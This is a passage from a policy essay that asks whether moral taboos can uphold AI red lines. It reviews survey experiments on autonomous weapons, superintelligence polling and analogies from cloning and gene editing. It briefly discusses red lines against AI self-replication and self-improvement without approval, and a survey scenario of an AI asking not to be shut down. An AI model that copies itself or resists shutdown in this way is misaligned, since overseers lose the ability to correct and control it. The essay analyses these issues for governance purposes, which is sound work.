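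Asking people whether they agree with a moral statement is an even weaker test of whether their objections depend on consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking people whether they agree, for example, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. It acknowledges that testing whether opposition depends on outcomes would require questions that vary the outcomes.

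Varying the outcomes can also distort people's answers. When people in Friis and Riley's survey rated the same occupation a second time, they could see that only the AI's performance had changed, and some may have raised their rating because they thought they were expected to. The jump from 30% to 58% may therefore overstate how sensitive people are to results, just as a single hypothetical question may understate it. The survey's hypothetical AI was also both better and cheaper. Tetlock's work suggests that people would view these two improvements very differently, because better results for patients or defendants may be sacred while lower costs are not.

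Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment to separate objections that depend on consequences from those that don't. The registry entry describes the design but reports no results. About 1,500 Americans read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. The AI acts either alone or with a human who authorises or can override each decision. Participants first choose between a human system and an AI system with no stated difference in results. The AI's advantage then rises in steps from 1% to 30% and, for those who still refuse it, up to 100%. Anyone who still refuses the AI at 100% is classed as a "never-switcher".

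Participants go through these steps separately for how well the system performs, how fairly it treats people and how much money it saves. If the theory of taboo trade-offs applies to AI, money should produce more never-switchers than performance or fairness. If the numbers are about equal, participants probably object to the machine itself, whatever it offers.

Chan and Kurtis also try to make participants' answers cost them money. They have set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, and participants can cancel the donation, change it by half, leave it unchanged or double it. Leaving it unchanged earns a bonus of 75 cents, while doubling it earns nothing. But the choice takes effect for only one participant chosen at random, so doubling the donation costs a participant about a twentieth of a cent on average. An answer meant only to express an attitude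 therefore costs almost as little as in an ordinary survey. Participants also know that the researchers will send a summary of the results to policymakers, which gives committed opponents a reason to answer "never" even if they have a price.

The grading task used by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues is better in this respect, because participants gave up a benefit of their own. A study that combined the two designs, with real losses and gradually increasing benefits, would be more informative than either alone.

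### How these objections compare with red lines

Even a sincere and unconditional objection helps a red line only if it is an objection to something the red line would prohibit. The *Global Call* warns mainly of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and loss of human control, while the surveys mostly covered art, companionship, jobs and the law.

| What some people refuse | Nearest proposed red line | Overlap |
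|---|---|---|
| AI-generated art | None | Little or none |
| Romantic companions, AI therapists | AI must never pass itself off as human | Partial, because most users know that they are talking to a machine |
| AI that judges legal cases | No machine may decide alone to kill a person | Substantial, because a machine decides a person's fate in both |
| Automated clergy and childcare | None | Little or none |

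The overlap is greatest for legal judgment. Someone who thinks a defendant deserves to be judged by another person has much the same reason to think that a machine should not decide to kill a soldier or civilian. This is the ICRC's argument from dignity about weapons. It would be useful to know whether the same people hold both views.

AI judging is also the case where it is easiest to find a sacred value that favors using AI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a paper on the economics of advanced AI, suggests that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might become "untenable" to leave many decisions to error-prone people. An advocate of AI judges could point to an innocent man whom a tired human judge had sent to prison, and ask why he should have lost ten years of his life so that other people could feel comfortable about the procedure. This argument weighs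 justice against justice rather than against money, and the experiments on tragic trade-offs suggest that many people who had said "never" would then start to weigh the two.

Absolute objections may matter less for engineered pandemics. People oppose an AI system that could help someone make a pathogen because of the deaths that might follow, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether they would still oppose it if it proved safe. An objection that depends on consequences is enough to sustain a red line as long as people believe the danger is real. But if a company or government convinces people that it has dealt with the danger, those who object only to the harm have no reason to keep objecting.

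Human control is a more promising candidate for a taboo because most people seem to support it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which 85% of Americans said that AI should remain subservient to humans, although 71% thought sentient AI would deserve respect. In their own study, people accepted shutting down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. Participants didn't have to give anything up for human control in either case, so the results don't show that they would insist on it regardless of the consequences. "Subservient" is also vague enough that a company could satisfy most people that humans were in charge by keeping an off switch, even if using it would be too disruptive to be a real option.

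## Whether objections to autonomous weapons survive the promise of military advantage

Surveys can test whether people still object to autonomous weapons when told that these would win more battles, or save more soldiers or civilians, than weapons under human control. Political scientists have argued since 2013 about how to interpret the results.

### Carpenter's survey and Horowitz's experiment

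The argument began with the Martens Clause of the Hague Conventions, under which states should consider the "dictates of the public conscience" when no treaty covers a weapon. Campaigners against autonomous weapons said that the public conscience supported a ban, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter set out to test that claim.

In May 2013 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans, on Carpenter's behalf, how they felt about letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. Carpenter reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) that 55% were against it, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. Nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly against it. Some critics thought that the phrase "killer robots" frightened people into opposition, so she varied the wording at random. Opposition was much the same when the question said "fully autonomous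 weapons", according to her university's announcement, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013).

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. As she wrote in Good Authority, supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, while opponents often mentioned humanity, conscience and civilians. One opponent wrote that in war it is sometimes "better to lose ground but save one's soul". This person had considered military disadvantage and accepted it, which is what defenders of taboos hope to find. Other opponents worried that the machines would malfunction or that terrorists would hack them, and better engineering might win those people over.

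International polls gave similar results. In December 2018, 61% of people across 26 countries opposed using the weapons in war and 22% supported it, according to Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. India was an exception, with 50% in support, and Israelis were evenly split. Two thirds of the opponents, or about 40% of everyone surveyed, said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill (Amnesty International, 2019). Two years later, opposition across 28 countries was 62%, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). The polls measured how people felt about the weapons, but not what they would give up to avoid them.

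Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, tested whether military advantages change people's views of the weapons. He asked some Americans a version of Carpenter's question without any context. Others read, for example, that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were (or weren't) more effective than the alternatives. Without context, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) describes what is evidently the same experiment, dating it to 2015. Support was 41% when the weapons were for attack and worked no better than others, and 61% when they protected American soldiers and worked better. Support also rose when other countries or violent groups were developing them.

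*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) concludes that opposition depends on context, and that it is too early to say the weapons offend the public conscience. Carpenter disagreed in a reply on Duck of Minerva, arguing that Horowitz had asked leading questions. His scenarios mentioned only the weapons' advantages, and never the possibility that they might slaughter civilians or attack their owners. She thought this pushed people to consider usefulness and forget morality, when a conscience is supposed to restrain the pursuit of usefulness. She also noted that 50% of respondents stayed opposed even after reading about the benefits. That figure can't describe the same group as the 61% in favour, so it presumably comes from a version that promised less.

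Horowitz answered that he had left out the drawbacks because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to know how firm their opposition was. If the promise of safer troops had not changed their views, that would have been strong evidence that it was firm. He pointed out that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answers to a question without context may be first reactions that won't last. He also doubted that conscience excludes weighing consequences, since someone who expects the weapons to spare civilians might favour them on moral grounds.

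Horowitz's design is more useful for judging how long a red line will last, since a general who wants the weapon will mention its benefits. But his results show more resistance than his conclusion suggests. In the version with the fewest benefits, 59% did not support the weapons. Better performance and safer troops reduced this to 39%, so they won over only about a third of the people who had been opposed or unsure. Carpenter is also right that a real debate would include the drawbacks, whereas the experiment tested only the effect of unanswered arguments for the weapons.

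The student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News described a later lecture by Horowitz in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It reported him as saying that people were more likely to support the weapons when the question concerned costs and benefits rather than morals, even when they read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. If this account is accurate, getting people to weigh costs and benefits would itself increase support, whatever the calculation shows, which is what defenders of taboos fear.

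### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

An advocate of autonomous weapons can also promise to save civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested that promise on 999 Americans. In their scenario, a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria learns of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can send a drone whose human pilot chooses the target, or one whose computer program does. Neither option endangers the UN's troops, but the drone may mistake civilians for insurgents.

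Different groups read different things about that risk:

| Risk of hitting civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

(The last three percentages are approximate, because they are converted from the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report.)

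When the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten people wanted a human to choose the target. But most people chose the machine once it was even modestly safer for civilians. So for many of them, human control seems to work only as a tie-breaker between equally safe options.

About a third of people still objected to autonomous weapons when told the machine had a military advantage, and a much larger advantage persuaded hardly any more of them. We would expect this from people with a protected value, who don't respond to the size of the benefit, but also from people who didn't believe the figures.

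In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at an average of about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the two risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted one, so fear of mistakes explains only part of the aversion.

Rosendorf and colleagues also tested an objection that campaigners often raise, that nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. An additional group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would answer for any unlawful killing, but this made them no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it.

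The other objection is the ICRC's argument from dignity. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants said how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that execution by a machine would be a worse violation of a prisoner's dignity. People who agreed more strongly had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone. But they too seemed willing to set that concern aside when the piloted drone was more dangerous to civilians.

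Few people seem to think about the weapons in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by one drone and by the other. Still, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing, and some participants in the main experiment wrote that killing should be done "by human hands". People can therefore hold much the same view as the ICRC without expressing it in terms of dignity.

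Given these results, campaigners will probably attract the most support now by warning about malfunctions, but they may lose that support if the machines improve. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend combining such warnings with the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself. They also caution that the public may turn against a ban if the weapons become better than people at telling civilians from soldiers.

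Americans may have been unusually easy to persuade, or may have cared less about how terrorists die. To test this, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*, in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity made no significant difference, and information about risk affected people's views in similar ways in all four countries. Support was highest in China, although 60% of Chinese respondents had opposed the weapons in the 2018 poll. In a 2024 Japanese survey described by Biały and colleagues, people showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

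In all these experiments on risk, refusing the autonomous weapon means accepting more civilian deaths. That is a tragic trade-off, and people's willingness to accept the weapon to save civilians doesn't show that they would accept it to save money. Chan and Kurtis's planned experiment, which offers savings and better performance separately, should help settle this.

Autonomy may also weaken the punishment that a taboo relies on. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how much the machine did by itself (*The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, 2025). The more autonomous it was, the less people blamed its operator when a mistake killed civilians. An officer who worries about blame would therefore have a selfish reason to leave the decision to the machine. But the blame might shift to the commander who deployed it or the minister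 who bought it, which would give them more reason to be careful.

Zwald and colleagues found that autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was. This finding is hard to reconcile with the estimates of 55% and 37% in *Algorithmic Aversion?* People may distrust an autonomous drone mainly when a survey presents it alongside a piloted one.

### When rivals and allies build the weapons

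A simpler argument for crossing the line is that others are already crossing it. A 2018 Brookings poll of 2,000 American internet users found that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. In that case, 51% of men and 39% of women were in favour. In the lecture that the student newspaper reported, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms suddenly go away when they hear that adversaries have the technology.

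In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) revisited the question with 2,500 Americans, after AI had become more familiar and the world less stable. They told some participants that rival countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons, and others that allies were. Both messages raised support for the weapons. They conclude that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon.

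Fear explains why news about rivals has this effect, but it less obviously explains the effect of news about allies, whose weapons are unlikely to be aimed at Americans. Perhaps people infer that the weapons work, or that their own country will fall behind. They may also conclude that the taboo is weaker than they had assumed. A taboo has to be shared, and if respectable democracies are building the weapon, respectable people apparently don't find it unthinkable. In the model by Fershtman and colleagues, the penalty for breaking a taboo is smaller when fewer people obey it. News about allies could weaken a taboo in the same way, so allies' weapons programmes might threaten a country's red line as much as enemies' programmes do.

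However, competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People who hear that a rival is arming apparently want their own country to arm too but are no less keen on an agreement, as we would expect in an assurance game. A government could therefore build the weapons and negotiate limits on them without losing much public support for either. This supports the view that limits need reciprocity and inspection, but gives little reason to expect public horror to stop one country from arming while its rivals do.

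### Moral objections that depend on results

People who change their minds in these experiments haven't necessarily abandoned a moral view. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) separates two questions that earlier surveys did not distinguish: whether a person's attitude is a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the weapon itself or what the weapon does. Combining them gives four kinds of reasoning. The names below come from a version of the paper published in 2020, and the examples are illustrative.

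| | About outcomes | About the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral outcome: "They will kill too many civilians" | Moral instinct: "A machine should never kill a person" |
| **No moral conviction** | Operational outcome: "They won't work well enough" | Technology sceptic: "I don't trust machines" |

Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. Moral conviction was common, but opponents objected for different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether the weapons protected civilians.

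Suppose a woman thinks it is deeply wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians than necessary. She will oppose autonomous weapons while she believes they kill more civilians than soldiers do, but if she learns that they kill fewer, the same conviction will lead her to demand them. A poll would show a moral opponent becoming a supporter, though her moral view hadn't changed. Many of the people who switched to the safer drone in *Algorithmic Aversion?* may have reasoned this way.

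Carpenter was right that the survey respondents who opposed autonomous weapons had moral reasons, and that is probably what matters for the Martens Clause. But better technology could answer a concern for civilians, whereas it could not answer the belief that killing requires a human conscience. Only people with that belief object regardless of the consequences, as a taboo requires. Many people probably hold both views and don't know which matters more to them until they have to choose, in a survey or a war.

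### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots*, by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, suggests that horror at autonomous weapons doesn't make people wary of other military uses of AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7.

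Three of the uses were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In two others, AI identified targets for air strikes or suggested attacks during combat. In the last, an AI-controlled defence system destroyed enemy units without human intervention. This was the least popular use in every country, and removing the human lowered support more when the system was lethal.

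Although fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular option, its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 on the 1-to-7 scale (the paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place) only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. This seems to contradict the polls in which about 60% of people were opposed.

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. The question described a defensive system and mentioned "enemy units", which could mean tanks or missiles instead of people. Whether a weapon is used for defence or attack seems to matter a great deal. In a 2015 international online survey described by Biały and colleagues, 56% said that lethal autonomous weapons should not be developed or used, but 85% said that they should not be used for attack. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition.

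They also compared what predicts people's answers. Standardised coefficients put the predictors on a common scale, so that a larger number means a stronger association with support, and a negative number means an association with opposition:

| Attitude | All six military uses | Fully autonomous lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
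| Machines must not make life-and-death decisions | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition to lethal autonomy barely predicted people's views of military AI in general. It did predict opposition to fully autonomous lethal force, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor of views on such force. People who expected AI to help the economy and improve government were more likely to accept a machine that destroys enemy units by itself. People with hawkish views about military force were also more likely to support military AI.

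If enthusiasm for everyday AI makes people more tolerant of autonomous weapons, each useful new assistant or medical tool could weaken the taboo a little, without anyone making an argument about war. A disaster involving civilian AI could strengthen it. But the survey measured both attitudes only once, so it can't show that one causes the other. General optimism about technology or trust in institutions might produce both.

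The association of −0.17 is surprisingly small given the wording of the questions. To measure principled opposition, the researchers asked people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and whether lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Anyone who fully agreed with both should have given the autonomous system the lowest score. If most of them had, the association would surely have been much stronger. Some may have made an exception for defence, or pictured a missile rather than a soldier. Others may hold what Baron and Leshner called "strong opinions, weakly held".

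Unexpectedly, people who thought AI riskier were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may want their country to have a dangerous technology because they assume its enemies will. Some respondents may also give high numbers to every question, which would push all the coefficients upwards and obscure some of the effect of principled opposition.

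This opposition is narrow, which helps a red line in one respect. Unlike the general distaste for civilian AI, objections to lethal autonomy concentrate on one recognisable act, as Schelling's argument about simple lines requires. But an army can do a great deal just short of that act, and people rated systems that pick targets or propose attacks more favourably.

### Whether opinion reaches the people who decide

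Public attitudes matter to a red line only if officials care about them, and there is some experimental evidence that they do. Allison and colleagues cite three studies. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that politicians' views on international issues change when they see opinion data. Smetana and colleagues (2025) found that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons.

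These studies concern military force, foreign policy and nuclear weapons, so applying them to autonomous weapons takes some guesswork. Officials who respond to public opinion can endanger a taboo as well as protect it. If voters come to believe that autonomous weapons would save their soldiers' lives, a minister who had meant to hold the red line may cross it because the public wants it.

Soldiers could also resist autonomous weapons. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, 73% of active-duty personnel opposed them (65% strongly), compared with 55% of the whole sample. Most supporters gave the protection of troops as their reason, yet the troops were the least enthusiastic group. An army whose members find a weapon repugnant would be slower to ask for it. But a sample of 1,000 Americans can't have included many serving soldiers, and the survey is more than thirteen years old. The percentages also don't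 show whether the soldiers objected on principle or just doubted that the machines would work.

Leaders may also see advantages that surveys of the public don't cover. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, researchers who surveyed British members of parliament and the public argue that a state might automate nuclear launch to coerce others. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. The threat might be more believable if a computer would launch the missiles automatically. The military advantage comes from removing the human who could refuse, so better accuracy would not answer the objection, and the state would lose the advantage if it restored human control.

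Officials also help create the public opinion that is supposed to restrain them. Horowitz points out that people learn about foreign policy largely from governments, campaigners and other informed groups, whose framing shapes what they think. A defence minister who wants autonomous weapons can announce that a rival is building them, or publish tests in which they hit fewer civilians, and the experiments suggest that support will then rise. The minister therefore has less reason to worry about the 55% or 60% who object in an ordinary poll than about those who would still object after hearing the case for the weapons. Campaigners can respond, but they rarely have access to the intelligence or the test results.

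Even public opposition that survives such arguments may not be enough to stop a government from using autonomous weapons. Carpenter compares these weapons to torture, which a majority of Americans opposed throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when pollsters described cases in which it would work. As she argues, this is good evidence that the public conscience can resist appeals to necessity. But the US government tortured prisoners during those same years, often in secret.

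## Whether a taboo can attach to a capability as well as to a use

Torture has a victim and a torturer. When photographs from Abu Ghraib prison came out in 2004, Americans could see what their soldiers had done to prisoners and could identify the soldiers. An AI system's ability to do something terrible is much harder to see. The system is stored as a file of numbers that looks like any other such file, and even the company that trained it may not know about the ability until somebody runs the right test.

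A taboo may be harder to attach to a capability than to its uses, because outrage seems to need a visible act, an identifiable wrongdoer and a sharp boundary. The hospital story, in which a director weighs a child's life against new equipment, outraged readers partly because it had all three. An AI capability can lack all of them. It can emerge gradually from the work of hundreds of engineers and be discovered only late, in testing. It also has good uses, since a system that can design a toxin can probably design a medicine.

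### Four proposed lines

| Proposed line | Visible act | Identifiable wrongdoer | Sharp boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine kills without a human decision | A death, though not the missing decision | The commander, perhaps | Clear in words, blurred in practice |
| No AI help in making biological weapons | Only after an attack or a test | The attacker, less clearly the AI company | No |
| No AI that replicates itself | A copy, if anyone notices it | Whoever designed or released it | Fairly clear for copying, unclear for self-improvement |
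| No superintelligence | Perhaps none until too late | The company that builds it | No |

The red line on killing is the one a taboo could best sustain, and it limits a use of AI rather than a capability. Outsiders would still struggle to check whether a human had really made the decision to kill.

Participants in a London meeting reported on by The Future Society discussed banning any AI system capable of launching a nuclear weapon by itself. This is formally a limit on capability, but an unusually clear one, because a system can launch a missile only if someone has connected it to the controls. Inspectors could look for the connection, and the person who made it would be easy to blame. A taboo could probably attach to capabilities like this, which depend more on what people give a system access to than on how intelligent it is.

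A red line on biological weapons can rely on an existing taboo. Several participants in London wanted to extend the Biological Weapons Convention and similar treaties to AI through court rulings, because they feared that a newly negotiated treaty would be weaker. People already find a man-made plague abhorrent, but there is no moment when an AI system visibly becomes part of one, because its answers range gradually from textbook biology to laboratory advice and most of the people who ask have innocent reasons.

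Testers can measure the danger with an uplift study, which compares people working alone with people who have AI help. If 8% of novices complete a dangerous step alone and 12% complete it with the system, the difference may be a strong reason to withhold the system, but few people will feel disgusted by it. The old taboo can still make it embarrassing for a company to argue openly for release, while experts decide how much help is too much.

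The best-known red line on self-replication comes from a group of leading scientists who met in Beijing in 2024. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, summarises it as a rule that AI systems must not copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance. Zeng and colleagues think the group drew up its red lines in a somewhat ad hoc way, without a theory to justify them. But people may not need a theory to be horrified by runaway copying. One of the novels the paper lists imagines a cancer treatment that turns into a self-replicating "Machine Plague", and readers presumably see what is wrong with that without being given a theory.

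Engineers copy AI models between computers all the time, so a forbidden copy looks exactly like a permitted one, except that nobody approved it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by a broad coalition of American and international groups, puts the duty on designers instead, who must not build systems so that they can self-replicate or autonomously self-improve. This identifies a wrongdoer, but a system that is good enough with computers may be able to copy itself even if no one designed it to. A taboo on self-improvement is harder still, because it is difficult to make people ashamed of something that respectable laboratories do every day. Participants in London pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit would be contentious.

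Superintelligence has the least definite boundary. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 forum post on what a global law against dangerous AI would forbid, lists seven properties that might matter, including breadth of ability, computing power and strategic awareness, but sets no threshold for any of them. According to the post, "human level" may also be the wrong place to look for a line, because a system that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might start a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise a picture of a cat.

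The post expresses the hope that a shared understanding of the danger would be enough, since most people already avoid eating unidentified mushrooms without any law against it. But this is prudence rather than a moral taboo, because nobody thinks eating the mushroom is wicked. Prudence works well when the danger is obvious, the benefit is small and the harm falls on whoever takes the risk. A company building superintelligence expects an enormous benefit, and the harm would fall on everyone, not just the company.

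### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, the most prominent attempt to forbid a capability outright. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

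The Statement calls for a prohibition that should not be lifted before there is both broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters disagree about whether this is a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", unlike the temporary pause that the institute proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

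Russell's reading fits the text better. Someone who thinks it is taboo to sell children wouldn't ask for a ban that lasts until scientists agree the sales are safe. The Statement sets a conditional limit, though a demanding one because it puts the burden of proof on the developers.

The condition about public support is more unusual, because a company could prove its system safe and still not have permission to build it. If enough people thought superintelligence wrong in itself, the prohibition would stay in place whatever the evidence, so the Statement could protect a taboo without expressing one. It would stop protecting the taboo if most people changed their minds. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether support was strong enough, which leaves room for the arguments a simple line is supposed to prevent.

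A poll that the institute published with the Statement gives some indication of how many people already think superintelligence is wrong in itself. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. On AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, 64% wanted no development either ever or until someone had shown that it could be controlled and made safe, including 30% who said never. For AI that merely matches human experts, 17% said never, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

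The 30% figure is better evidence of absolute objection than many survey answers, because these respondents could have chosen "only once it is safe" and didn't. Some may simply doubt that anyone could ever prove it safe. But the gap between 17% and 30% suggests that the prospect of machines surpassing people raises objections beyond a general dislike of AI.

Most respondents seem to have weighed reasons on both sides. Solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI for 67% of them, and possible human extinction was a good reason not to for 66%, so at least 33% must have accepted both. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which goes well beyond these results. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, but the other 95% includes about 11% who would leave it to normal business processes,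 and others who were unsure.

Shame would matter most among people who work in AI, but 52% of the AI workers in the poll supported unrestricted development. Even more of them supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both, and a sample of 2,000 can't have included many AI workers. Knowledge of the technology doesn't seem to weaken support for this limit, though. Among respondents who knew most about what AI could already do, 72% wanted to stop or wait, compared with 49% of those who knew least.

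Public support for limiting superintelligence is almost as high as for banning lethal autonomous weapons, the most familiar limit on use. In the poll reported in the *Declaration*, 69% of likely voters wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe. In a survey described by the University of Maryland, 74% of Americans who had read arguments on both sides favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but people evidently support banning a capability even without a visible act to prohibit.

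People can support banning something without being horrified when someone sets out to do it. Poll respondents were told that Meta and OpenAI had publicly said they intended to build superhuman AI, and companies don't usually announce that they plan to break a taboo. According to The Decoder, the institute's 2023 letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace. Many people now want to forbid superintelligence, but few seem to think less of a person for working on it.

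### Cloning, edited babies and mirror life

Biologists have been more successful at holding back from things they could do. When scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the idea of cloning a person caused immediate revulsion, and within a year nineteen European countries had signed an agreement to ban it. Almost three decades later, there is no verified human clone.

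The taboo applies to producing a cloned baby, however, and scientists have kept developing the ability to clone. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys. Governments that opposed cloning babies disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos, which promised medical benefits. They gave up little by refusing to clone babies. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, infertile couples had other options, and a cloned soldier would take eighteen years to reach adulthood.

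Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that passes to its descendants, is a harder test because somebody has already broken the norm. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he had edited, and a court later revealed a third child. The case easily provoked outrage because it involved babies, a named scientist and a pregnancy that should never have begun. He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan (about $430,000), according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. As of mid-2026, no other births were publicly known.

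As with cloning, the norm has held better for births than for laboratory research. In 2026 a team at Columbia University reported using a more precise technique to edit human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Chinese researchers had been doing similar work since 2017. Alexis Komor, a stem-cell researcher quoted by Scientific American, thinks the Columbia team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academics and opened the way to enhancement. The team's leader, Dieter Egli, disagrees and notes that the method was toxic to embryos. Nobody has gone to prison for this work, which may make the next step towards a birth easier.

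Other restraints also do much to reinforce shame. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that the Broad Institute, which licenses some of the leading editing tools, bars companies from using them for heritable changes. In the United States, the regulator can't consider a trial. A start-up called Preventive has nonetheless raised about $30 million, with OpenAI chief Sam Altman among its early backers, although it says it isn't preparing to implant an edited embryo, according to reporting summarised in Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*. It is looking at countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. Two other start-ups have closed, but a news item republished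 by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes this to money and internal conflict rather than disgrace.

Even the norm's defenders mostly describe it as temporary. Three professional bodies in gene therapy reaffirmed their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) also calls for at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) calls for a temporary moratorium too. Better techniques could resolve the safety concern. So although the public may experience the norm as a taboo, for many of the experts it rests on conditions much like those in the Statement.

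Because there is little medical need for editing, people have also given up little by keeping the norm. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year, or roughly one in 300,000. The number is larger elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, there are perhaps thousands of couples whose embryos would all have sickle cell disease.

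At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, the biotech founder Max Berry drew a different conclusion from the same figures. He argued that if editing is hardly needed against disease, its real purpose is enhancement, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Experts doubt that editing can deliver this. If it ever does, parents who obey the norm will give up an advantage that other parents take, and the norm will face the kind of competitive pressure that limits on AI already face.

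The proposed restriction on mirror life comes closer to limiting a capability itself. Mirror cells would use mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural organisms, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards a mirror cell, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. They said nobody should create the bacteria unless compelling evidence showed they were safe. The line is fairly sharp, because it allows mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs, and forbids only living mirror organisms.

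Nobody has crossed the red line on mirror life, but nobody could have done so yet, since the scientists thought that building a mirror organism would take at least a decade. They also gave up little money or power by stopping. Their reasons are about consequences, and few people outside biology have heard of mirror life, let alone felt horror at it. The episode is encouraging mainly because the researchers acted before anyone could build one or had started a business that depended on it.

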